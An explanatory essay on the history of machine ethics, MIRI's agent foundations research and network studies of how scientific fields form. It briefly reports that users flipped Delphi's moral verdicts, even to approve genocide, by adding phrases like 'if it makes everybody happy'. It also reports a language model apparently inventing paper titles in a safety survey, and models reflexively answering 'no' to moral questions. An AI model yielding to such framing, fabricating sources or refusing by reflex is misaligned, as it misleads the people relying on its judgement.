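The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started with a top-down design. Users of their program Jeremy estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, and the program multiplied each estimate by its likelihood and added up the results. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) acknowledges that most ethicists reject the theory behind Jeremy because it can justify killing one person to save five.

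The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered only intuition as a way to tell which duty is stronger. With Chris Armen, the Andersons built MedEthEx to learn how to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

MedEthEx handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (fully satisfied) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

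In one case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The ethicists' answer was to try again to persuade him to accept treatment.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
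| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Accepting scores only +1 for autonomy because the decision rests on a false belief. A fully autonomous refusal would make it +2.

The team gave the program four such cases, and then the same four with the options swapped, as examples of wrong answers. The program searched for conditions on the differences that covered every right answer and no wrong one. It found four, and one option beats the other if its differences meet any of them:

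| Condition | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Any | +3 or more |
| B | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| C | +1 or more | Any | −2 or more |
| D | Any | +3 or more | −2 or more |

Trying again in the cancer case meets condition C. Accepting the refusal reverses the signs, to −2, −2 and +2, and meets none of the conditions.

Under the rule, a health worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal isn't fully autonomous, the worker should try again when accepting it would lead to preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible versions, with three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The worker should accept the refusal in 11 of them and try again in 7.

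The Andersons reported that the rule's answers to the 14 cases it hadn't seen matched the consensus of ethicists, and that as far as they knew nobody had stated the principle before. This is impressive for a rule learned from four examples, but an ethicist could have settled all 18 cases in an afternoon. People also did the scoring, which was the hardest part, and changing one score could change the decision. If a doctor decided that the cancer patient's refusal was fully autonomous, accepting it would have a difference of +3 for autonomy, meet condition A and become the right answer.

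The Andersons later used the same rule in EthEl, a system for elderly patients. It decided when to remind someone to take medicine and when a refusal was serious enough to report to an overseer, such as a doctor.

### Forty-eight machines and no common test

The Andersons presented Jeremy at a 2004 AAAI workshop and helped to organise a symposium on machine ethics the following year. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) records that the symposium brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was. A special issue of a computing magazine followed in 2006, then Wallach and Allen's book and, in 2011, a collection edited by the Andersons. The Andersons' project website, *Machine Ethics*, lists later work, including GenEth, which extended MedEthEx's approach.

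The best count of what the field built is in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues. They searched eight databases without a date limit, got 706 results, followed up the references, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. The earliest was from 1994, so the field had produced about two a year. They left out purely theoretical work and usually counted similar systems by one author once, so the total understates the field's activity, though probably not vastly.

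More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. A proof can establish that a machine obeys its specification, but not that the specification is ethical. Researchers rarely published their code, and the field had no benchmarks, standard tasks or agreement on the correct output. Tolmeijer and colleagues saw signs of clusters of scholars who confirmed one another's assumptions and had little to do with other clusters.

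They found no common standard in moral philosophy either. Fifteen of the papers used a theory of duties or rules, nine used one that judges actions by their consequences, and none relied purely on virtue ethics, which is about character. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argued that robots that weigh consequences are much easier to build than robots with duties. Researchers still built more robots with duties, perhaps because rules suit the logical methods that most of the field used.

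The Andersons sensibly worked around this disagreement by choosing medicine, where ethicists agree more than in most areas, partly because bioethics was already an established field. But nearly three-quarters of the surveyed papers weren't about any particular domain. Without a hospital or company that wanted the result, nobody outside the field was there to judge whether a machine was any good.

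Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, brought new people into the field. Vishwanath and colleagues found a steady rise in such papers from 2020 to a peak in 2023, though the numbers are small, and they give their sample size as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another. Many of the tasks were toy problems. In two papers, a program learned to play "vegan" Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. In another four, all by one team, a program learned to put rubbish in a bin and not throw it at others.

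Few teams used one another's tasks, and teams generally compared an ethical program with one that had no ethics, so the results couldn't show which approach to ethics worked better. Tolmeijer and colleagues had made a similar complaint four years earlier. A lack of money doesn't explain this failure well because, as they pointed out, anyone with a computer could contribute. The field lacked a shared method, so each new prototype gave the next researcher little to build on.

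### Whether to build them at all

Some ethicists thought that trying to build moral machines was a mistake. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) pointed out that guards make lawnmowers safer and sensors make lift doors safer, without anyone proposing to give these machines morals. They wanted engineers to treat robots the same way, by designing them to be safe and limiting where they work.

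They also argued that a machine can be useful in a matter of life and death without making the moral decision. Their example, Corti, is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the operator. They worried that calling a robot "moral" would encourage people to believe it cared about them. They wanted the development of commercial moral machines to stop until machine ethicists gave better reasons for building them.

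*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. They agreed that the research was valuable but disagreed about why. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wanted to learn what an ethical machine would require but was sceptical about using one in the real world. The Andersons wanted to keep people in charge wherever the ethics was in dispute. Ben Byford made the best practical point, that some decisions come too fast for human supervision. For instance, the passenger in a self-driving car may not be paying attention when the car needs help.

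Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They consider this a crude explicit ethical agent that engineers could probably build already. They answer the objection that people disagree about ethics by arguing that all plausible theories condemn killing people for fun, and that soldiers and doctors already have codes that are widely, if not universally, accepted.

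The critics had the stronger argument about the machines of 2018. In the car example, the engineers who chose the counting rule made the moral decision before the car left the factory, so it isn't clear what calling the car an ethical agent adds. But limiting where a machine works is a solution only if the machine has a narrow job. It helps much less with a chatbot that people consult about their marriages, tax returns and dying parents.

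### AI ethics and alignment

By 2019 Poulsen and colleagues were calling machine ethics the smaller branch of AI ethics. The other branch, which was far larger, studied how developers should behave and had already led to principles, standards and guides to good practice. Companies and regulators could immediately act on its findings about problems such as unfair lending software, but they had no use for machine ethics research on examples such as vegan Pac-Man.

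AI ethics also gained places to publish. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched the titles of papers at six leading AI and robotics conferences for words related to ethics, and suggested that the subject might deserve dedicated tracks there. A separate conference on AI, ethics and society began the same year, and machine ethicists published in it too. According to *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (2026), publications in the wider field more than doubled in two major databases, growing especially fast between 2023 and 2024.

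Alignment researchers came to the original question because they worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. In 2012 Muehlhauser, whose later study of young fields informs much of this history, and Louie Helm wrote "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". They argued that human values are too complex to specify easily, and that a very powerful machine with the wrong goals could be disastrous. They recommended basing a machine's goals on what people would want under ideal conditions. Their title still used the older field's name, but from about 2014 "value alignment" and then "alignment" became the usual terms for this work.

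Some of the change was therefore only in name. Vishwanath and colleagues list "value alignment" among the terms that researchers have used interchangeably with machine ethics. A 2015 paper by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong appears in both their review and the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. The entry *Machine Ethics* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes the field's aim in terms similar to Moor's, as making machines that consider the moral implications of what they do.

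Machine ethics took most of its methods from other fields. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published an influential version in 2004, the same year as Jeremy, and did not draw on machine ethics. In one later project, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like. Vishwanath and colleagues included it in their review but doubted that it had much to do with ethics.

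Their doubt points to the most important difference between the two fields. A machine that learns what its owner wants will also learn the owner's faults, whereas MedEthEx learned from ethicists and could disagree with the doctor using it. But preferences are much easier to collect than verdicts that ethicists agree on. Developers could ask thousands of people which of two answers they liked better, train a model on the replies and measure whether it had improved. This gave alignment a shared method, which machine ethics still lacked.

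### Delphi and the language models

The original question came back in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online. Its developers had trained a language model on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, a bottom-up approach on a scale that nobody at the 2005 symposium could have attempted. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In the developers' tests, human judges agreed with about 92 percent of its answers.

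Members of the public soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could turn Delphi's disapproval into approval, even of genocide. Delphi's verdicts had no principle behind them that anyone could inspect when it went wrong. The Andersons would not have accepted it as an explicit ethical agent, because they required a machine to justify its decisions by citing a principle. But Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on moral examples might qualify.

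General-purpose chatbots then began to answer moral questions, though nobody had designed them as moral machines, and researchers started testing them in ways Moor had proposed. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from a *New York Times* ethics column written by a philosopher, though the raters may have valued fluent writing as much as good judgement.

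Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found a more basic fault the same year. The language models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral questions, so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question without changing the dilemma. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The reversals were a failure of consistency, the first quality the Andersons required of an ethical theory, though newer models may do better.

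MoReBench, also from 2025, comes closer to the common test that machine ethics lacked. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them, such as whether it identifies the relevant considerations and weighs them against one another. Models' scores on mathematics and programming tests didn't predict their scores on MoReBench. The results depend on which criteria its experts chose, but different teams can use it to compare their systems.

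### What was absorbed and what lapsed

Machine ethics never reached critical mass, although people still publish under its name. Other fields have absorbed its bottom-up approach and its question of how AI systems should handle moral problems. Far more people now work on that question than ever called themselves machine ethicists, and they have the money and computers to try their ideas on systems that people use.

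The most important systems now make little use of explicit ethical rules. MedEthEx had four short conditions that a hospital committee could read and have changed, and a program could check them for contradictions across every possible case. A language model can state a principle when asked, but that principle doesn't necessarily control its next answer. This is a serious loss only if people could have written such rules for more than a few narrow dilemmas, and the 48 machines offer little evidence that they could.

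Some work on explicit rules continues. Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the 2024 review, has worked on formally verifying the ethical choices of autonomous systems. That remains a reasonable approach for a machine with a narrow job. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought ordinary safety engineering would be enough for such machines.

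## Agent foundations research, 2013 to 2026

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, asked how anyone could be confident that a machine far cleverer than its designers would reliably pursue any particular goal, whereas machine ethicists mostly asked which principles a machine should follow. The field's main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which closed its agent foundations team in 2024.

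MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. As MIRI later recounted, Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation began working on how to make such an AI safe. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

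### Why MIRI wanted new mathematics

The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), came out the following year. It gave the example of a program that designed circuits by imitating evolution. The program was meant to produce an oscillator, which generates a regular signal, and it found a circuit that used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation without those computers would never have revealed this. A superintelligent machine could find far stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein thought that passing tests would not be enough. Developers would also need to know exactly what problem the machine was supposed to solve and why its design could be expected to solve it. The second question had to wait for real designs, but they thought work on the first could begin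 at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but the idea made clear what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

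Agent foundations researchers chose problems that few people were studying, that allowed immediate progress, and that they thought it unsafe to leave to AI systems. One problem was how an agent should act when others can predict its decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Mihály Bárász and colleagues wrote programs that could read each other's source code and decide what to do based on what they could prove about their opponent. Some of these programs reliably cooperated with one another, and opponents couldn't exploit them.

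A reader who commented on MIRI's agenda doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. The reader thought that safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would help enormously. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that applications often come before theory, but argued that theory should come first where mistakes could kill people. That is a good reason to want the theory early, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it by then.

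### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system called T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The AI can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, because a successor it could predict that well wouldn't be any cleverer. It has to reason in general terms:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
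2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If T can prove that a statement S is true whenever T proves S, then T can also prove S. An AI that trusted T's proofs in general could therefore prove anything.

For example, let S be the statement "it is safe to drain the reactor's coolant", and suppose T can prove that if T proves S, then S is true. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true". The argument then runs as follows:

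1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves that T proves L. Combining this with what L says, T proves S.
2. By assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, S is true.
3. That is exactly what L says, and T can carry out all of this reasoning itself. So T has proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, step 2 gives S.

T has now "proved" that draining the coolant is safe without using a single fact about the reactor.

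One remedy is to give the first AI a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses T alone. But every successor has to be weaker than its parent, so an AI that starts with ten levels of extra assumptions can approve a chain of only ten successors, and the last of them can't approve any. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found some technical ways around this. One of them shows that the obstacle isn't absolute, though nobody would want to build the AI it describes. That AI can trust an endless line of successors, but it also believes that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other.

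Real AI systems seldom prove anything before they act, so the whole problem may be an artefact of using formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein replied that many of the same difficulties carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. But Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with this observation but add that he didn't prove that such agents would preserve their properties. Their paper, published 12 years after his remark, moves the work towards more realistic agents by sketching basic results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. Researchers call these "tiling" results because each agent passes its properties on to the next, like a repeated tile.

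In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who had worked on MIRI's team, also asked for help with the problem. One commenter questioned how much Löb's theorem really matters, since an AI might become very powerful while part of its learning algorithm stayed fixed, and showing that such a system is safe could be easier. This is a sensible way to narrow the problem, but it doesn't help with an AI that can rewrite the fixed part.

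### Probabilities for unproved statements

MIRI's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), concerns uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could calculate but hasn't yet. The paper introduces the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so the laws of probability require a perfect reasoner to be equally sure of both. Those laws don't allow for someone who hasn't done the calculation yet, but a mathematician, or an AI planning its next move, is nearly always in that position.

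The proposed solution treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 70 percent likely and will buy or sell at that price. Each day, a theorem prover publishes more proofs, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders place orders.

The table shows one set of trades from the paper. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader thinks its price is too high and sells one share. A seller receives the price now and owes $1 if the statement turns out to be true.

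| Statement | Price | Trade | Cash paid | Value if Goldbach is true | Value if Goldbach is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90¢ | Buy 4 | $3.60 | $4 | $4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5¢ | Sell 3 | −$0.15 | $0 | $0 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98¢ | Sell 1 | −$0.98 | −$1 | $0 |
| Total | | | $2.47 | $3 | $4 |

The trader gains 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false. The reasoner may lose a trade like this occasionally, but not forever. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. A gain or loss is possible if it is consistent, by simple logic, with the proofs published so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out a day's orders grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

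This one condition has many consequences:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at the bottom, sell it at the top, and gain 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share.
- Prices pick up patterns before there are proofs. Suppose the market charged 5 cents for "this digit of π is a 7", for digits so far along that no efficient method predicts them. About a tenth of them are 7s, so a trader would gain an average of 5 cents per share, or about $50 over 1,000 digits. It could limit its risk by holding no more than one unsettled share at a time. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.
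- Some paradoxes become harmless. Consider a statement that says its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is lower, the statement is true and everyone should buy, and otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. The rules forbid traders from changing their orders abruptly at an exact price, so there is always a price in between at which they do neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined orders can make almost no profit. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists 12 properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner. The group designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed. This was an advance,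 since earlier proposals had met only some of the requirements. One attractive proposal, by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, could not even be approximated by computer.

The result left the practical problem open. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing time, doesn't choose which questions to work on, and makes no decisions. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and nobody can calculate in advance how long that will be. If there were a formula for how many days the market needs to price each theorem close to $1, a program could use it to decide which statements are provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

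*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and builds on it, so theorists were still finding it useful eight years after the original paper. The proofs behind logical induction also gave the field results that anyone with the training could check, which machine ethics never had. But a proof can't establish that a theorem will help to align a real AI system, and the field had no way to test that.

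### What MIRI said had failed in 2020

In July 2016, shortly before logical induction appeared, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on systems that learn from data, which would take about half of the researchers' time. Earlier that month, MIRI had renamed the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" to help people tell the two apart, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

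In 2017 MIRI began a third line of work, which became its largest and was mostly kept secret. The researchers hoped to build AI that was easier to align and didn't depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or the team had done the work badly.

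MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) makes clear that this concerned the work begun in 2017, though people have sometimes taken it as an admission that agent foundations had failed. In the same post, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations theory as its most interesting public research of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. MIRI presented them as a successor to the "cybernetic agent model", in which an agent and its surroundings exchange signals through a stable channel. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which covers agents whose list of hypotheses may not include the true one.

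Still, the distinction is less reassuring than it seems, since agent foundations researchers avoided the 2020 verdict partly because their leaders had already put most of their effort into other work. Their organisation, MIRI, also had few large backers. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million in 2020, roughly two-thirds of the support MIRI reported for that year.

### The closing of the team

MIRI's leaders came to think that no technical research was likely to succeed in time. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive in nine years. Meanwhile, politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore made policy and communications its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human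 AI. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than some colleagues and thought people shouldn't attempt alignment with their present mental abilities, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

A dissenting footnote to the new strategy argued that research was still what MIRI did best, and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators develop safety standards. But in June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered redirecting the team or keeping it as an independent, separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but had rejected both options.

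MIRI wasn't short of money. MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The closing therefore resembled the end of von Foerster's laboratory more than a general loss of funding, since each group lost the support of two particular people. The laboratory lost its supporters when the Air Force officials lost their jobs, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky withdrew their support because they no longer had confidence in the research.

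One commenter on the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would stop funding research that the halt was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee thought it was good that the field existed. The commenter had a strong point, because a halt lasting decades would remove lack of time as a reason to abandon slow theoretical work. MIRI would then need a separate reason to doubt the theory.

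### Looking for a new home

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported that he had been out of work for over a month and hadn't yet secured a grant. He had opened a Patreon account so supporters could pay him directly, but didn't expect it to become his main source of income. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue much as before, so he planned to keep working on tiling.

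Demski also disagreed with some of his former colleagues about secrecy. He felt somewhat burned out by it, and thought that research slowed considerably without the feedback from publishing. Secrecy also makes the field's record harder to judge. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser complained that the organization had deliberately withheld most of its work, and asked for a list of its outputs and budgets.

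An outsider helping the team find a legal sponsor had at first thought the closure was a serious mistake. After talking to the researchers, the outsider decided they would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and choose problems without depending on leaders who doubted the work. But the researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda, and the most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individuals.

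The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE, has since tried to rebuild the community. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for 30 participants. AFFINE lists 19 mentors, including Demski and Kosoy. The organisers argue that alignment researchers still lack the concepts they need to state their central problems, and that funders push newcomers towards questions that produce results within months. The organisers asked participants not to attempt anything they could make much progress on in a month. Participants taught one another and rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

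A scattered field needs those contacts to reach critical mass. The ratings are weaker evidence, since people usually enjoy a month of good conversation whether or not it leads to good research. The seminar may have been right to protect slow thinking, but it gave funders very little to judge it by.

AFFINE cannot yet replace MIRI as an institutional home. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a $79,000 grant to AFFINE from the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2025, and a page on Manifund, a website for funding small projects, shows a later donation of $10,000. Together, these would pay for one full-time alignment researcher for about nine months at $10,000 a month, the rate a commenter on Demski's post suggested. AFFINE may have other funds, but MIRI (2024) put its own total expenses at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, although only part of that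 paid for agent foundations.

### Has the field stalled?

The 2025 Shallow Review of AI safety research lists 10 outputs for agent foundations and 44 for sparse coding, a method for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The survey's categories exaggerate this gap because they separate agent foundations from tiling agents, with 4 outputs, and from two related agendas. Natural abstractions, with 10, asks how minds form concepts and whether different minds arrive at the same ones. The learning-theoretic agenda, with 6, is Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents from the theory of machine learning. Together the four categories have 30 outputs, if none appears twice.

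Even these numbers are only a rough guide. The survey's compilers spent about two hours on each entry and labelled each list "some outputs". After publication, a commenter from the company AE Studio reported that all three outputs listed for the company's agenda had made-up titles, although the links worked. A critique in the same entry didn't seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented them. Those errors were in a different part of the survey, but they are a good reason not to rely on small differences between counts. More importantly, a count for one year can't show whether a field is growing.

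Evidence about jobs is more informative, and it mostly suggests a stall. MIRI, the field's largest employer, has left it, and as of late 2026 the recent items on MIRI's updates page are all about governance and communications. Some smaller groups remain, such as Dovetail, led by former MIRI fellow Alex Altair. The 2026 seminar shows that people still want to enter the field, but it was much smaller than artificial life's yearly conference, which draws about 400 researchers, and some participants wanted to work on governance or public communication rather than theory.

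There is a good case that Kosoy's agenda continues the earlier work. Infra-Bayesianism addresses decision theory, agents that are part of their environment, and the combination of probability with logic, all of which were in the 2014 agenda or grew out of it. The case is weaker for natural abstractions, which overlaps with the old agenda mainly on how to connect an AI's concepts to human ones. If both count as agent foundations, the field has kept many of its problems but changed its methods. Without them, only a handful of researchers with uncertain funding still work under the original name.

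Nobody has yet demonstrated a way to apply this theory to real systems, and some critics see none. Logical induction is too slow to run on any useful problem, and the tiling results are for idealised agents. These limits don't prove that the theory can't be applied, since Shannon's ideal chess player was equally impossible to build. But Shannon also described how a practical program could approximate his ideal player, and researchers in agent foundations have no comparable method for neural networks. To close the team, MIRI's leaders needed only to believe that developing such a method would take longer than the time available, not that the theory was worthless.

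Agent foundations has probably stalled, though two and a half years is too short to be sure the stall will last. It is certainly short of critical mass, because it can't yet pay for the people it attracts. The example field of 40 people needed six recruits a year to stay the same size. One seminar of 30 would supply a year's recruits if a fifth of the participants found paid work in the subject. AFFINE plans a second seminar in January 2027 and hopes to start a longer fellowship. To prepare for both, its three organisers asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months.

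## Statistical studies of how fields form and collapse, 2009 to 2026

The 2026 seminar on agent foundations was partly an attempt to put scattered researchers in contact. Physicists and sociologists have tried to measure how much contact it takes to form a field, though they usually count co-authorship, which is a more formal kind of contact. Other researchers have measured how fields decline gradually or collapse, and economists have studied what happens when a field suddenly loses a leader or its funding. Nearly all of this work concerns large or well-funded areas of science, and some of it is no use for a field of fifty people.

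### The giant connected component

In a field's co-authorship network, each dot is an author and each line joins two people who have written a paper together. A young field's network has many separate clusters, often one for each research group. As people change jobs and start new collaborations, the clusters join up. Eventually one cluster, called the giant connected component, may contain most of the field's authors, linked by chains of co-authors. Physicists compare its formation to percolation, in which the pores of a rock link up until water can seep all the way through.

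Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) proposed in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* that successful fields go through such a transition and that "pathological" ones seemingly never do. According to the project's final report, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), the team searched publication databases for eight fields, including string theory, quantum computing and cold fusion, and experts in each field checked the results.

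They found that the total number of links in a field is roughly *E* × *N*^*a*, where *N* is the number of authors so far, and *E* and *a* are numbers fitted to each field. Every link belongs to two authors, so the average number of links per author is

*k* = 2*E* × *N*^(*a* − 1)

For quantum computing, *E* is 0.38 and *a* is 1.22, and the giant component appeared when the field had 171 authors.

1. The exponent *a* − 1 is 0.22, and 171^0.22 is about 3.1.
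2. Twice *E* is 0.76.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 links per author.

Each time the number of authors doubles, *k* rises by about 16 percent. By 2005 quantum computing had 7,518 authors, and the formula gives them an average of 5.4 links each. If *a* were exactly 1, the exponent would be zero and the average would stay at 2*E* however many people joined, because newcomers would keep arriving in groups as isolated as the existing ones.

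Cold fusion was the only field in the project whose *a* was consistent with 1. It took off in 1989, when two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. By 2005 the field had 871 publications and 1,637 authors but no giant component. Research on H5N1 bird flu did form a giant component, although it had only 604 publications and 1,281 authors in the same dataset, so cold fusion's size doesn't explain why it lacked one.

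Bettencourt and Kaiser think shared concepts and techniques allow separate groups to work together. That fits cold fusion, since a laboratory that can't reproduce another's result has little to build on. But a lack of collaboration could also have kept shared concepts and techniques from developing, because scientists who feared for their reputations had good reason not to put their names on a cold fusion paper. Cold fusion is also only one example, which isn't enough to support a claim about pathological fields in general.

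### No universal threshold

*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) extended the work to nine fields, all of which had formed successfully. The table shows six of them.

| Field | Authors when the giant component appeared | Links per author, from the formula | Links per author, counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 7.44 | 3.67 |
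| Scrapie and prions | 61 | 5.01 | 2.03 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 1.09 | 1.65 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 2.36 | 2.85 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 1.93 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 3.18 | 3.05 |

The thresholds range from 18 authors to 6,285, so they don't show how many people a new field needs. The formula is also unreliable near the transition. In Bettencourt and Kaiser's results, it overestimates the links for five of the nine fields, and for two of those its estimate is more than twice the direct count, although they warn that it tends to underestimate the links in small networks.

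The thresholds probably also depend on how the researchers searched for papers. For H5N1, the search in the 2008 report found 604 publications up to 2005, while the later one found 86,885 up to 2011. Some of that growth is real, because bird flu became a major worry in those years. But the count for carbon nanotubes fell from 30,521 to 13,500, even though the later search covered six more years.

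The 2015 paper also claims, more ambitiously, that all nine fields approached the transition in the same mathematical way, much as different liquids boil at different temperatures but follow the same laws. The fit implies that a field at this point looks like a string of tight groups with weak links between them. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence only suggestive because the data near the transition are noisy.

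Weak links between teams matter more than the average number of links per researcher. If fifty researchers work in ten teams of five and publish only with their own teammates, each has four links and the network has no giant component. Nine papers, each by one person from one team and one from the next, would join all ten teams into a single chain while raising the average only from 4 to 4.36.

### Fields that never join up, and fields that come apart

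Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the idea on fields that hadn't been chosen for their success. They used a computer to sort 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, with no information about authors. In 22 topics, separate groups of authors first joined into a loose, tree-like network and then became densely connected. Randomly chosen papers didn't show this pattern, so the topics seem to correspond to real communities.

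Some of the other topics stopped at the tree-like stage. Others never formed a giant component, including the mechanical properties of materials, which is not a pathological subject. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports a similar result for three social science fields. Co-authorship in economic sociology, social network analysis and web science became denser over time, but none of them formed a giant component. The paper attributes this to the fields having several centres of collaboration, or none. A missing giant component is therefore weak evidence that a field has failed, especially in subjects where people often write alone.

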